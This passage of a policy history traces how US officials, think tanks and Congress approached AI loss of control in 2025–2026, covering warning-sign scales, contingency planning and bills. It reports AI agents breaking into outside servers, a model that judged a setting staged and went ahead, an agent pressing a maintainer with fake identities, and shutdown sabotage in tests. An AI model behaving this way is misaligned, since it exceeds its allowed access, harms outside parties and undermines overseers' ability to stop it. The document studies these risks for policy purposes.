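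The Senate Banking Committee's hearing in June 2026 covered innovation, affordability and American dominance in AI, but Feith said at the outset that he would focus on competition with China and export controls. By then, an independent estimate put the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. The median, about 660,000, represented roughly a third of China's total computing power. These figures are not directly comparable with the one Beall cited for 2024, and the wide range shows how little outsiders knew. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) asked the senators to pass six bills on chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud access and the copying of American models.

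Feith also cited Mythos as a warning of how powerful AI hacking tools might become, and he expected similar shocks in biology. He used it to argue that strict export controls were consistent with light regulation at home, since the United States would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. Members at the April roundtable had discussed the same model as a reason to worry about AI itself, while Feith treated it as a reason to keep chips from China.

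These omissions do not prove that Chhabra, Pottinger or Feith thought loss of control unlikely. Two of the three hearings were explicitly about competition with China, and H200 sales were an immediate policy question on which a former official could offer practical advice. But Beall's hearing had a similar title, and he still discussed loss of control. A government background helped all of these witnesses speak with authority about China, but it did not make them more likely to discuss loss of control. Clark, who had no comparable background, devoted more of his testimony to it than Chhabra, Pottinger or Feith did.

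On September 30, 2026, after the summer's incidents, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing specifically on rogue AI. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the witnesses as prominent researchers and legal experts in AI and cybersecurity.

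## Loss of control as a problem of warning signs and contingency plans, 2025–2026

Most of the former officials who testified in these years talked about chips, but analysts at RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology kept working on loss of control. They presented preparing for it as work that national security staffs already know how to do. RAND's analysts listed it among the emergencies for which the government should write plans, and the Institute's analysts proposed watching for it much as intelligence officers watch for signs of a missile launch.

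Gladstone AI had already asked for warning signs and contingency plans in 2024. Loss of control was also the first of three scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), whose methods came from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Specialists in those fields prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come.

### RAND's five problems

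In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on what AGI could mean for national security. On March 25, three months before Beall addressed the House committee, Mitre presented the paper's argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. He had spent more than a decade at the Defense Department and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), SMA's summary of a talk he gave that June in a Pentagon-sponsored speaker series.

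Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators to imagine that an AI company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He then described five problems that AGI could create. One country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate. AGI might gradually shift the balance of power toward the countries that adopted it best, since military history suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. A system might act as a "malicious mentor" and talk nonexperts through making dangerous weapons. AGI might become an "artificial entity", with enough autonomy to count as an actor in world affairs. And the race to build it might start a war, because governments would act on what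 they believed a rival was about to achieve.

Mitre classed loss of control under artificial entities. He described a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its confines and operates across the internet. Such a system might be misaligned, and in the extreme case, loss of control, its objective gives it a reason to resist being turned off. Gladstone had made that argument at length, but Mitre gave it one sentence and cited only the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to another Senate subcommittee.

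Mitre did not say how likely any of the five problems was. A planning office can work without such an estimate, because it routinely prepares for events that will probably never happen. The list also placed loss of control beside threats that defense officials already took seriously. But loss of control was part of one of the five items, and it was the only danger on the list that requires no rival state or malicious person. In his spoken opening statement, Mitre left out the sentences on misalignment and loss of control.

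He came back to the subject when a senator asked him about danger. The hearing was about how the Pentagon could use AI in cyber operations, and the other two witnesses worked for companies that sell AI to governments. According to the official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the only senators who attended were the chairman, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat. Rounds said the country could not slow down because its competitors would outpace it, and asked how to go ahead without losing sight of the dangers.

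Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that America should stay at the forefront, and he recommended that officials do three things. They should learn what the technology can do, so that a private company's work doesn't take them by surprise. They should look for military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon, and let operators experiment. They should also "have plans ready" for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. The search for a wonder weapon would pursue one of the dangers on his own list, and in his June talk he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse.

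When Rosen asked about guardrails, Mitre favored benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do, but said he would defer to the government on whether to regulate. Later he said the Pentagon should consider whether its AI-equipped weapons needed kill switches, and whether it could cut off a model that was "breaking out of the box". Rounds asked whether industry and the Pentagon had a regular forum for exchanging questions and ideas. Mitre said they had only ad hoc contacts, and no setting where people with security clearances could talk regularly. That gap would hamper any plan for a loss of control, since private companies build the leading systems and officials might learn of an incident only if a company told them.

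Press coverage of the hearing focused on other topics. The Washington Times (2025) led with the "wonder weapons", and *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2025) reported on the options for speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI against China.

### What a plan would contain

Mitre did not describe a plan for loss of control, but seven of his RAND colleagues addressed preparedness for such an emergency in a July 2025 report. They found that experts had not agreed on the best warning signs and that companies had set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They wanted developers to write and rehearse procedures for escalating an alarm, and governments to protect whistleblowers, track computing resources, and consider requiring incident reports. They admitted that ordinary cybersecurity tools might not contain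 an AI that was out of control, and that containment could fail if the AI gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, had to recommend a US response to an AI crisis. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues for such planning on the grounds that leaders seldom choose their crises, citing how the September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad.

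A year later, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, still found very little work on what to do once a system was operating outside human control. He proposed scaling the response to three classes of severity, with containment and "threat neutralization" first, and more resilient infrastructure to limit the damage. If loss of control means that nobody can regain control, a plan to regain it can work only before that point or in milder cases. In the extreme case that Mitre described, planners can at best reduce the harm.

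### Watching for signs

The Institute for Security and Technology focused on the period before control is lost. It used indications and warning, the intelligence practice of listing observable signs of a threat in advance and then watching for them. American analysts developed this method after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish an indicator, a theoretical development that would be worrying if it happened, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. An indication can set off a response that officials prepared earlier.

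The paper used its strict definition of loss of control, a state that the operator can no longer reverse. It applied the method only to general-purpose AI, chiefly language models and the agents built on them, and excluded AGI, the sole subject of Mitre's list. It illustrated passive and active loss of control with the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party and leaders came to run the system mainly to preserve it.

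The paper was based on four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts between April and October 2025, as well as interviews and the two crisis exercises. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the work. The paper argued that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make the risk a national security priority, and it proposed seven signs to watch.

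| Sign | Meaning | An example the authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a goal covertly while appearing to comply | Models behaved better when they showed awareness that they were under test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or coordinating with other AI systems around human control | Models learned to target the 2 percent of users open to manipulation and to treat the rest properly |
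| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | A coding assistant deleted a live database and created more than 4,000 fake user records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Seeking access, permissions, data or human help beyond set limits | None filed under this sign |
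| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a goal that fitted the training but was not the intended one | A game-playing agent learned to run to the right-hand edge, and ignored the coin when testers moved it |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing safety properties after release | Research on how ChatGPT's behavior changed over time |

The evidence is uneven. The database incident happened to a real customer, while most of the other examples come from experiments designed to provoke the behavior. The paper also counts insecure code written by AI assistants as goal misgeneralization, although human programmers write insecure code too, and it does not by itself show a loss of control. Treating ordinary defects as warning signs would produce many false alarms. The paper states that all seven signs had already appeared in experiments, academic research and real use, but it lists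 none of its 11 cases under one of them, unauthorized resource acquisition. *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026), a blog post published the same day, claimed only that "some of them" had appeared.

To turn signs into warnings, the paper proposed a color-coded scale from 0 to 5, modeled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels and DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness.

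| Level | What the watchers would have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more signs together in one system, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety measures |
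| 5 | Failed controls, corrections that do not work, and harm on a large scale |

The authors did not make any agency responsible for monitoring. They addressed the scale to AI companies, researchers and policymakers and said their own institute would keep monitoring, but it sees only what companies and victims publish. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma said policymakers do not need to master the technical details but must ask the right questions.

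In the Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, called for a council to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of AI warning signals and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. She thought the council would need no new agency or law, because her agency had already run a version that brought together AI companies, infrastructure operators and officials to share threat information.

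The least developed part of the method is what to do after a warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said that the method allows risk managers to carry out "scripted contingency response actions", but they wrote no script and left practical measures to later publications. Verma said the levels should help policymakers find the point at which to "pause, take stock, and stage a calibrated intervention". She put the decisive step between Levels 3 and 4, because people can still reverse the problem at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4. An official who followed the scale would therefore have to act by Level 3, but the scale does not specify what to do.

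### One sign from start to finish

Unauthorized resource acquisition shows how the procedure works, because real incidents tested it within six months. The analyst first defines it as an AI system's own effort to obtain something beyond the limits set for it, then lists the outward signs, such as unusual requests for permission, unexpected network connections or data leaving the system. This works only if someone has written down the limits and keeps records of what the system does.

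A warning sign appeared in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing reached Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The Institute for Security and Technology called this a clear case because the agents had no legitimate reason to be on the open internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with considerable help from its own AI-based defenses, and a company without them might have noticed later.

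The next step, ruling out innocent explanations, is harder. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organizations. Claude's instructions described the environment as simulated and without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one run, the model reasoned that its next action would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead. The institute counted this as unauthorized resource acquisition too, but the people who set up the test share the blame. The institute asked to see the instructions in such cases to separate the model's behavior from badly specified limits.

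The analyst then picks a level. On August 6 the institute chose Level 2 because it judged that the incidents had reached real systems and pointed to the same warning sign. Its own criteria suggest a higher level. Level 3 covers two or more signs in one system, and the institute found two in the Hugging Face case. Level 4 includes three or more signs in a single case, and the institute found three in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where an agent used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, which he refused to do. The wording doesn't make clear whether meeting one criterion is enough, and a skeptic could argue for a lower level because all these incidents began as tests. Two careful analysts could put the same events at Levels 2 and 4, which is a serious flaw in a scale for deciding when officials should act.

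The rating also depends on how far the agents worked together. OpenAI revealed on August 5 that its agents had collaborated while planning the Hugging Face attack, and the institute listed the nature of that collaboration among its open questions. The institute's definition of manipulation includes coordination among AI systems that gets around human control, so the Hugging Face case may have shown a third sign.

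In response, the institute published questions for policymakers and developers and called for continuous monitoring of agents. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Officials would probably have done the same after any large break-in. The institute did not describe any action that depended on the level.

### How well the method fits

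Intelligence warning assumes an adversary with a history. The US military's definition of an indicator refers to an adversary's intention or capability to adopt a course of action, and a Cold War analyst could compare a Soviet deployment with earlier ones. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the old models can be a poor guide to the new ones. According to OpenAI, earlier models had met the same obstacle as the Hugging Face agents and given up. The institute also judged that the agents were concentrating on finishing their tasks, so there was no hostile plan to uncover. Nobody has yet seen a loss of control in the strict sense, so nobody can check which signs come before one or in what order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept much of this. Their first reservation about the method is that "unknown unknowns" dominate, because future systems may escape control in ways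 that nobody foresaw.

The second assumption, that preparations are observable, holds better in some respects than it did in the Cold War. A developer can record everything its system does, whereas no intelligence service could record everything the Soviet general staff did. But the records help only if someone reads them. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and the company found it only when it searched in July. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and their written reasoning does not always reveal how they reached an answer. Those findings led the institute's working group to warn that tests before release will not be enough and that developers must keep monitoring systems afterwards.

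The weakest point is the time available to respond. The authors expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people months or years at the lower levels. But they concede that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI works so much faster than people that there may be too little time to intervene after detection. Both can be true, but together they mean that the useful warnings come early, when the evidence is ambiguous and a costly response is hardest to justify. A warning system can help then only if officials have already agreed what they must do at each level.

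### What survived and who adopted it

Loss of control remained the stated hazard when it was recast as a problem of warning signs and contingency plans. Mitre told senators about a machine that resists being turned off, and the institute's list includes deception and self-preservation. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent and National Security Council official who co-wrote the paper, also declined to make the problem about China. He put this more plainly than most people with his background had in Washington, saying in the institute's interview that AI loss of control could undermine human agency "regardless of which nation develops it", and that it "isn't about one country gaining advantage over another".

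The later papers dropped the call to stop or limit development. Gladstone had wanted licenses and a ceiling on training. Mitre agreed with Rounds that the United States should stay ahead and left regulation to others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mentioned the scientists who want binding international "red lines" but did not ask for any. Both institutes proposed to watch and prepare while development continued, which let officials take part without settling whether the technology should go ahead. By July 2026 the case for preparation had become an argument about competition. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), another RAND perspective, treats resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had likewise argued that putting innovation first did not remove the need for preparedness,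 and listed loss of control among the dangers.

This made the proposals easier to accept, but there is little sign that agencies have used them. Mitre offered his five problems as a checklist for the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon was writing. The Institute for Security and Technology did not name any agency that used its scale in its August assessment. In September 2026 it published a survey of how national security practitioners rate the risk. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, points out that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

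China moved first, at least on paper, when its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). That phrase could cover many kinds of incident, so it doesn't show that Beijing had loss of control in mind. But the plan was four months old when Thomas Mahnken told the House committee he doubted the Chinese were discussing such risks.

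## What Congress and the Pentagon adopted and what they left out, 2025–2026

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to study artificial general intelligence, but the section of the law that created the committee does not mention loss of control. The same law ordered guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. A bill that defines loss of control went to a Senate committee in September 2025 and had gone no further by June 2026. During 2026 the executive branch dealt with advanced AI through presidential directives, a voluntary accord with companies, and a task force under the director of national intelligence.

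| Measure | Latest known status | What it addresses | Documented role of the former officials or their organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Law since December 18, 2025; report due January 31, 2027 | Paths to AGI, adversaries' AI, and human override of military systems | Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped shape the text |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025; no action after referral as of June 2026 | Loss of control, and weaponization by adversaries | None known |
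| AGI Safety Act (Krishnamoorthi) | Announced June 2025; no enactment known | Loss of control | None known |
| AI Off Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Introduced by early August 2026; no enactment known | Loss of control | None known, though Moran had questioned Beall |
| Chip Security Act | Introduced May 2025; no enactment known | Rivalry with China | None known |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Signed June 5, 2026 | Faster military adoption of AI, with controllable systems | None known |
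| Senate language on AI and nuclear launch | Committee language, summer 2026 | Handing a launch decision to a machine | None known |
| Super Intelligence Force | At work since October 2026; findings due in February 2027 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" | None known |

### A committee to study AGI

Congress legislated on AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which makes it useful for passing AI proposals that would otherwise stall. The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption. Section 1535, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists under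 "Cyberspace-Related Matters", created the AI Futures Steering Committee.

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Four months earlier Rounds had chaired the hearing at which Jim Mitre of RAND described the dangers of AGI, but no known source says that Mitre's testimony led to the bill. The negotiators who merged the House and Senate versions of the defense act dropped AGI from the committee's title, though DefenseScoop still used the term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

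AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the services' deputy chiefs, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027. The public is entitled to see the unclassified part of the report. These provisions expire at the end of 2027.

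The term AGI appears in four of the committee's six duties. Congress did not define the term, although the same section defines "innovation ecosystem". The committee's forecasts would therefore depend heavily on whether its members chose a definition that today's best systems already meet or one that no system will meet for decades.

Two of the six duties concern how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI and how the United States could defend itself. The others cover the technology's likely path, its effects on military networks, and the Pentagon's policy and strategy for adopting it. Human control of the systems comes up only in the duty to write a strategy, which requires the committee to set out guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse, and to assess how AI would affect commanders, including people's ability to override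 it. These clauses are written for officers using systems that someone built for them. A system that escaped from a company's laboratory would not obviously fall under any of the six duties, except perhaps as part of a forecast.

The Pentagon was supposed to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, but does not appear to have announced that it did so.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the lobbying group led by former Army under secretary Brad Carson, says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of the provision. It makes similar claims about two other sections of the same act. These three claims are the only documented connections between the former officials, or their organizations, and an enacted measure. The group made them in a list of its own policy wins and does not identify any wording it supplied. The claims may well be accurate, since lobbyists routinely send draft text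 to committee staff. But they do not show whether any influence came from Carson's years at the Pentagon and in the House or from the group's staff having a useful draft at the right time. The group also praised the committee as a way to make sure that the country "will not fall behind in adopting the new technology", which is a different concern from loss of control.

Other sections of the act cover narrower parts of what Gladstone AI had asked for. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. Section 1513 orders security standards on theft, tampering and incident reporting for the AI that the Pentagon buys, and these will become conditions in the relevant contracts. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a framework for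 assessing the AI models that the department uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it lobbied directly for Section 1513 and helped keep Section 1533 in the final bill.

Congress therefore wrote Gladstone's concern about stolen models into law in a fairly recognizable form. Gladstone's call for forecasting and preparation was adopted in only one department. Testing became compulsory for the military's own models. The act does not require companies to have models tested or get permission before training or publicly releasing them.

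### Speed at the Pentagon

The officials who would staff the steering committee had instructions that favored speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The sentence is about the military's own use of AI, and "imperfect" covers minor faults as well as dangerous ones, so it does not amount to accepting a loss of control. But it settles a trade-off that Congress had asked the committee to study, before the committee could study it.

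Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a speech reported by Air University, the Air Force's education arm, listing test and evaluation among the barriers that the department would treat as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Mark Beall testified that the government would find out through testing whether people might lose control of a system. Hegseth may have meant only slow paperwork, but he also created a "barrier removal SWAT team" with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. The team cannot waive the assessments in Section 1533 of the defense act, which makes the act more important than its modest wording suggests.

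Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department was "AI-first with everything we do", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower progress, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with about 80,000 who had previously used AI across the department.

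Trump's directive falls somewhere between the January strategy and the caution of the 2024 reports. On June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and the Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". It brought the language of control into a presidential directive under Trump, as a quality standard for military equipment. Gladstone had made a similar argument in April 2025, when it warned that a weapon is useless if it behaves unpredictably.

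Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the Small Wars Journal. He interpreted the memorandum and an executive order on AI security signed a few days earlier as evidence of a "more cautious, custodial stance". The two readings use different baselines. The memorandum favors speed compared with Biden's policy, but it adds some supervision compared with Trump's first months in office, when he ordered officials to end Biden's rules on advanced models.

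Two provisions will show how much "controllable" means in practice. The Pentagon has to update its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, warned that the new version could radically change the American approach. Agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. If officials interpret that phrase broadly, a developer that refused a military use because it did not trust its own model could lose its contracts, even though such a refusal is one of the few safeguards that would come from people who know the model well.

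The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director. The commerce secretary is not among them, although his department runs the government's unclassified tests of AI models and the export controls on chips.

In the fiscal 2025 defense act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate Armed Services Committee took up AI and nuclear launch again in the summer of 2026, when it also sent the Senate its version of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Committee language is not binding until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Requiring human action for a launch guards against one clear case of passive loss of control, and a senator can support that requirement without believing in superintelligence.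 It offers less protection if the officer who must approve the launch relies on AI to warn of an attack.

Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon in June 2026, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress). The Rules Committee decides which such amendments reach the House floor, and many never do.

### Testing for loss of control

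The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would apply to private companies, while the defense act covers only the Pentagon. It would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold four senators proposed in their 2024 framework. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over their code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a covered system otherwise. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

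The program would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The list of such incidents begins with loss of control and separately includes scheming, in which a system deceives its operators. Weaponization counts only if the danger comes from a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government, which probably excludes ordinary criminals. China appears only indirectly, through a Commerce Department list of foreign adversaries. The incidents also include serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, gave civil liberties and labor protections the same prominence as national security.

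The bill's main gap is that a company must take part in the program before releasing a system, but the system does not have to pass. A developer could receive a classified report that its model subverts shutdown mechanisms and release the model the next day. Any remedy would come later, because the energy secretary would have 360 days after enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licenses and a licensing agency like the one Gladstone proposed.

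The bill's low bar for loss of control would also make the testers' estimates less useful. Almost every model sometimes acts against an instruction, so the estimated likelihood of an incident would be close to 100 percent for nearly all of them. That estimate would not help Congress tell a dangerous model from a merely unreliable one. The testers would have to rank incidents by severity, which the bill doesn't require.

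In other respects the drafters understood the problem well. A company would have to take part as soon as it moved to start a training run, so the government could examine a model before its release. That matters because the break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing. The program would also have to draft containment protocols and contingency plans, and develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The threshold would be harder to keep up to date, because a new one proposed by the energy secretary would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Gladstone wanted the regulator to move its thresholds as evidence came in.

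Three months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, Beall had asked the House for a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. He had also mentioned nationalization in a talk that spring. The bill resembles these ideas closely enough that influence is plausible. But no known source says that he, Gladstone or anyone else with a security background helped draft it, and many people in the small field of AI policy were discussing the same ideas.

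In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In The Washington Times (2026), Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called the bill the most direct legislative response available to the dangers of Anthropic's Mythos model. He wrote that no federal agency had the authority to review a model before release, and that "no decision-making body exists". He also described a narrower alternative that would require companies to notify the government before releasing a frontier model and to give trusted defenders early access. In support, he quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, where Beall runs government affairs.

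Meanwhile, the June executive order told agencies to produce a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and officials finished it by their August deadline. On August 4 the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People outside those talks therefore cannot tell whether its tests cover loss of control.

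### Off switches, values and chips

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the July incidents with the AI Off Switch Act. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), an opinion article on Lieu's website, calls it the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies that build frontier models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down if a catastrophe was imminent. SiliconANGLE (2026) described lawmakers as calling for a government-held switch, but the version in the opinion article leaves it with the companies.

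Of these measures, this one comes closest to addressing loss of control as safety engineers understand it, because it requires a way to shut the system down and does not depend on an enemy. A company can switch off the copies that run on computers it controls, but it cannot recall a model whose weights have been published or stolen. A system able to copy itself elsewhere would also escape the switch. Some models have interfered with shutdown procedures in experiments, so a company would have to test the switch against a system that resists being shut down.

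Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked Beall what red line China must not cross, also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious ones on to Congress. Both of his bills would apply to American companies, although he had emphasized China at the hearing. Beall may have influenced him, but a simpler explanation is that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the year between the hearing and the bills. No known source confirms either explanation.

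Two other House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set a single national standard for risk management, audits and reports of possible catastrophes. The article on Lieu's website concluded in early August 2026 that none of the bills had yet "translated into real accountability".

Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act is the oldest of the proposals to control AGI itself, and probably the least developed. He mentioned it as a bill he was working on in his opening remarks at the June 2025 hearing, before Beall had spoken. It would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. This directly addresses the original warning, but nobody knows how to verify that a system is aligned. A regulator can check whether a company has an off switch or filed a report on time, but checking whether a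 system shares human values would require agreement on which values, and a test that the system could not pass by pretending.

The Chip Security Act deals only with rivalry with China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and House members followed within days. It would require exporters to sell advanced chips with a way of verifying their location, so that officials could see when chips had been smuggled into China. When Beall told the House committee that June that tracking chips after sale was essential, he was supporting an idea already in a bill. Gladstone's 2024 plan had gone further, with chips that could detect whether someone was using them for a large training run. A location check would not show what anyone is training on a chip, and it would not constrain an American company at all. Even so, Congress was slow to act on chips, and in June 2026 David Feith was still asking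 senators to pass six bills on chips and related technology.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. He had already ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would "ensure that America continues to lead the world", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

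Having an intelligence chief lead the group was not a clear victory for those who had spent four years presenting AI as a national security problem. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, came to the job from finance and takes his preferred model from there. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he cited the way financial regulators had worked out risk models with the industry. The members named in press reports include Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth, with David Sacks, who had attacked the doomers, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Beall, Carson and the Harris brothers are not on the list.

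The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Its findings are due 120 days later, around February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report. At the meeting, the members agreed to commission a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The areas are cybersecurity and biosecurity, which concern familiar forms of weaponization, and "model control and accountability".

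That phrase is the closest the Trump administration has come to putting loss of control on a formal agenda for AI in general, as opposed to military equipment. To an AI researcher, control of a model means that it does what people tell it to and stops when they say so, but an official who has spent a career on sensitive technology could as easily take it to mean control over who has access to the model. The published accounts of the meeting do not make clear which meaning the members intended.

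The Force also plans a system for AI companies to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. People carry out hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), so a model that misbehaved on its own might have to count as an "other issue". In practice, the officials seem to interpret their task more broadly. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that they warned companies not to delay notifying the government.

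Michael is in charge of building the reporting system. His office also houses Hegseth's team for removing barriers to AI, and the department's AI chief reports to him. The law also makes him a member of the AI Futures Steering Committee. The same official is therefore responsible for speeding AI into military use and for receiving warnings that might justify slowing it down. He could use the warnings well, since he will know what the military is about to deploy, but he will also have a reason to discount them.

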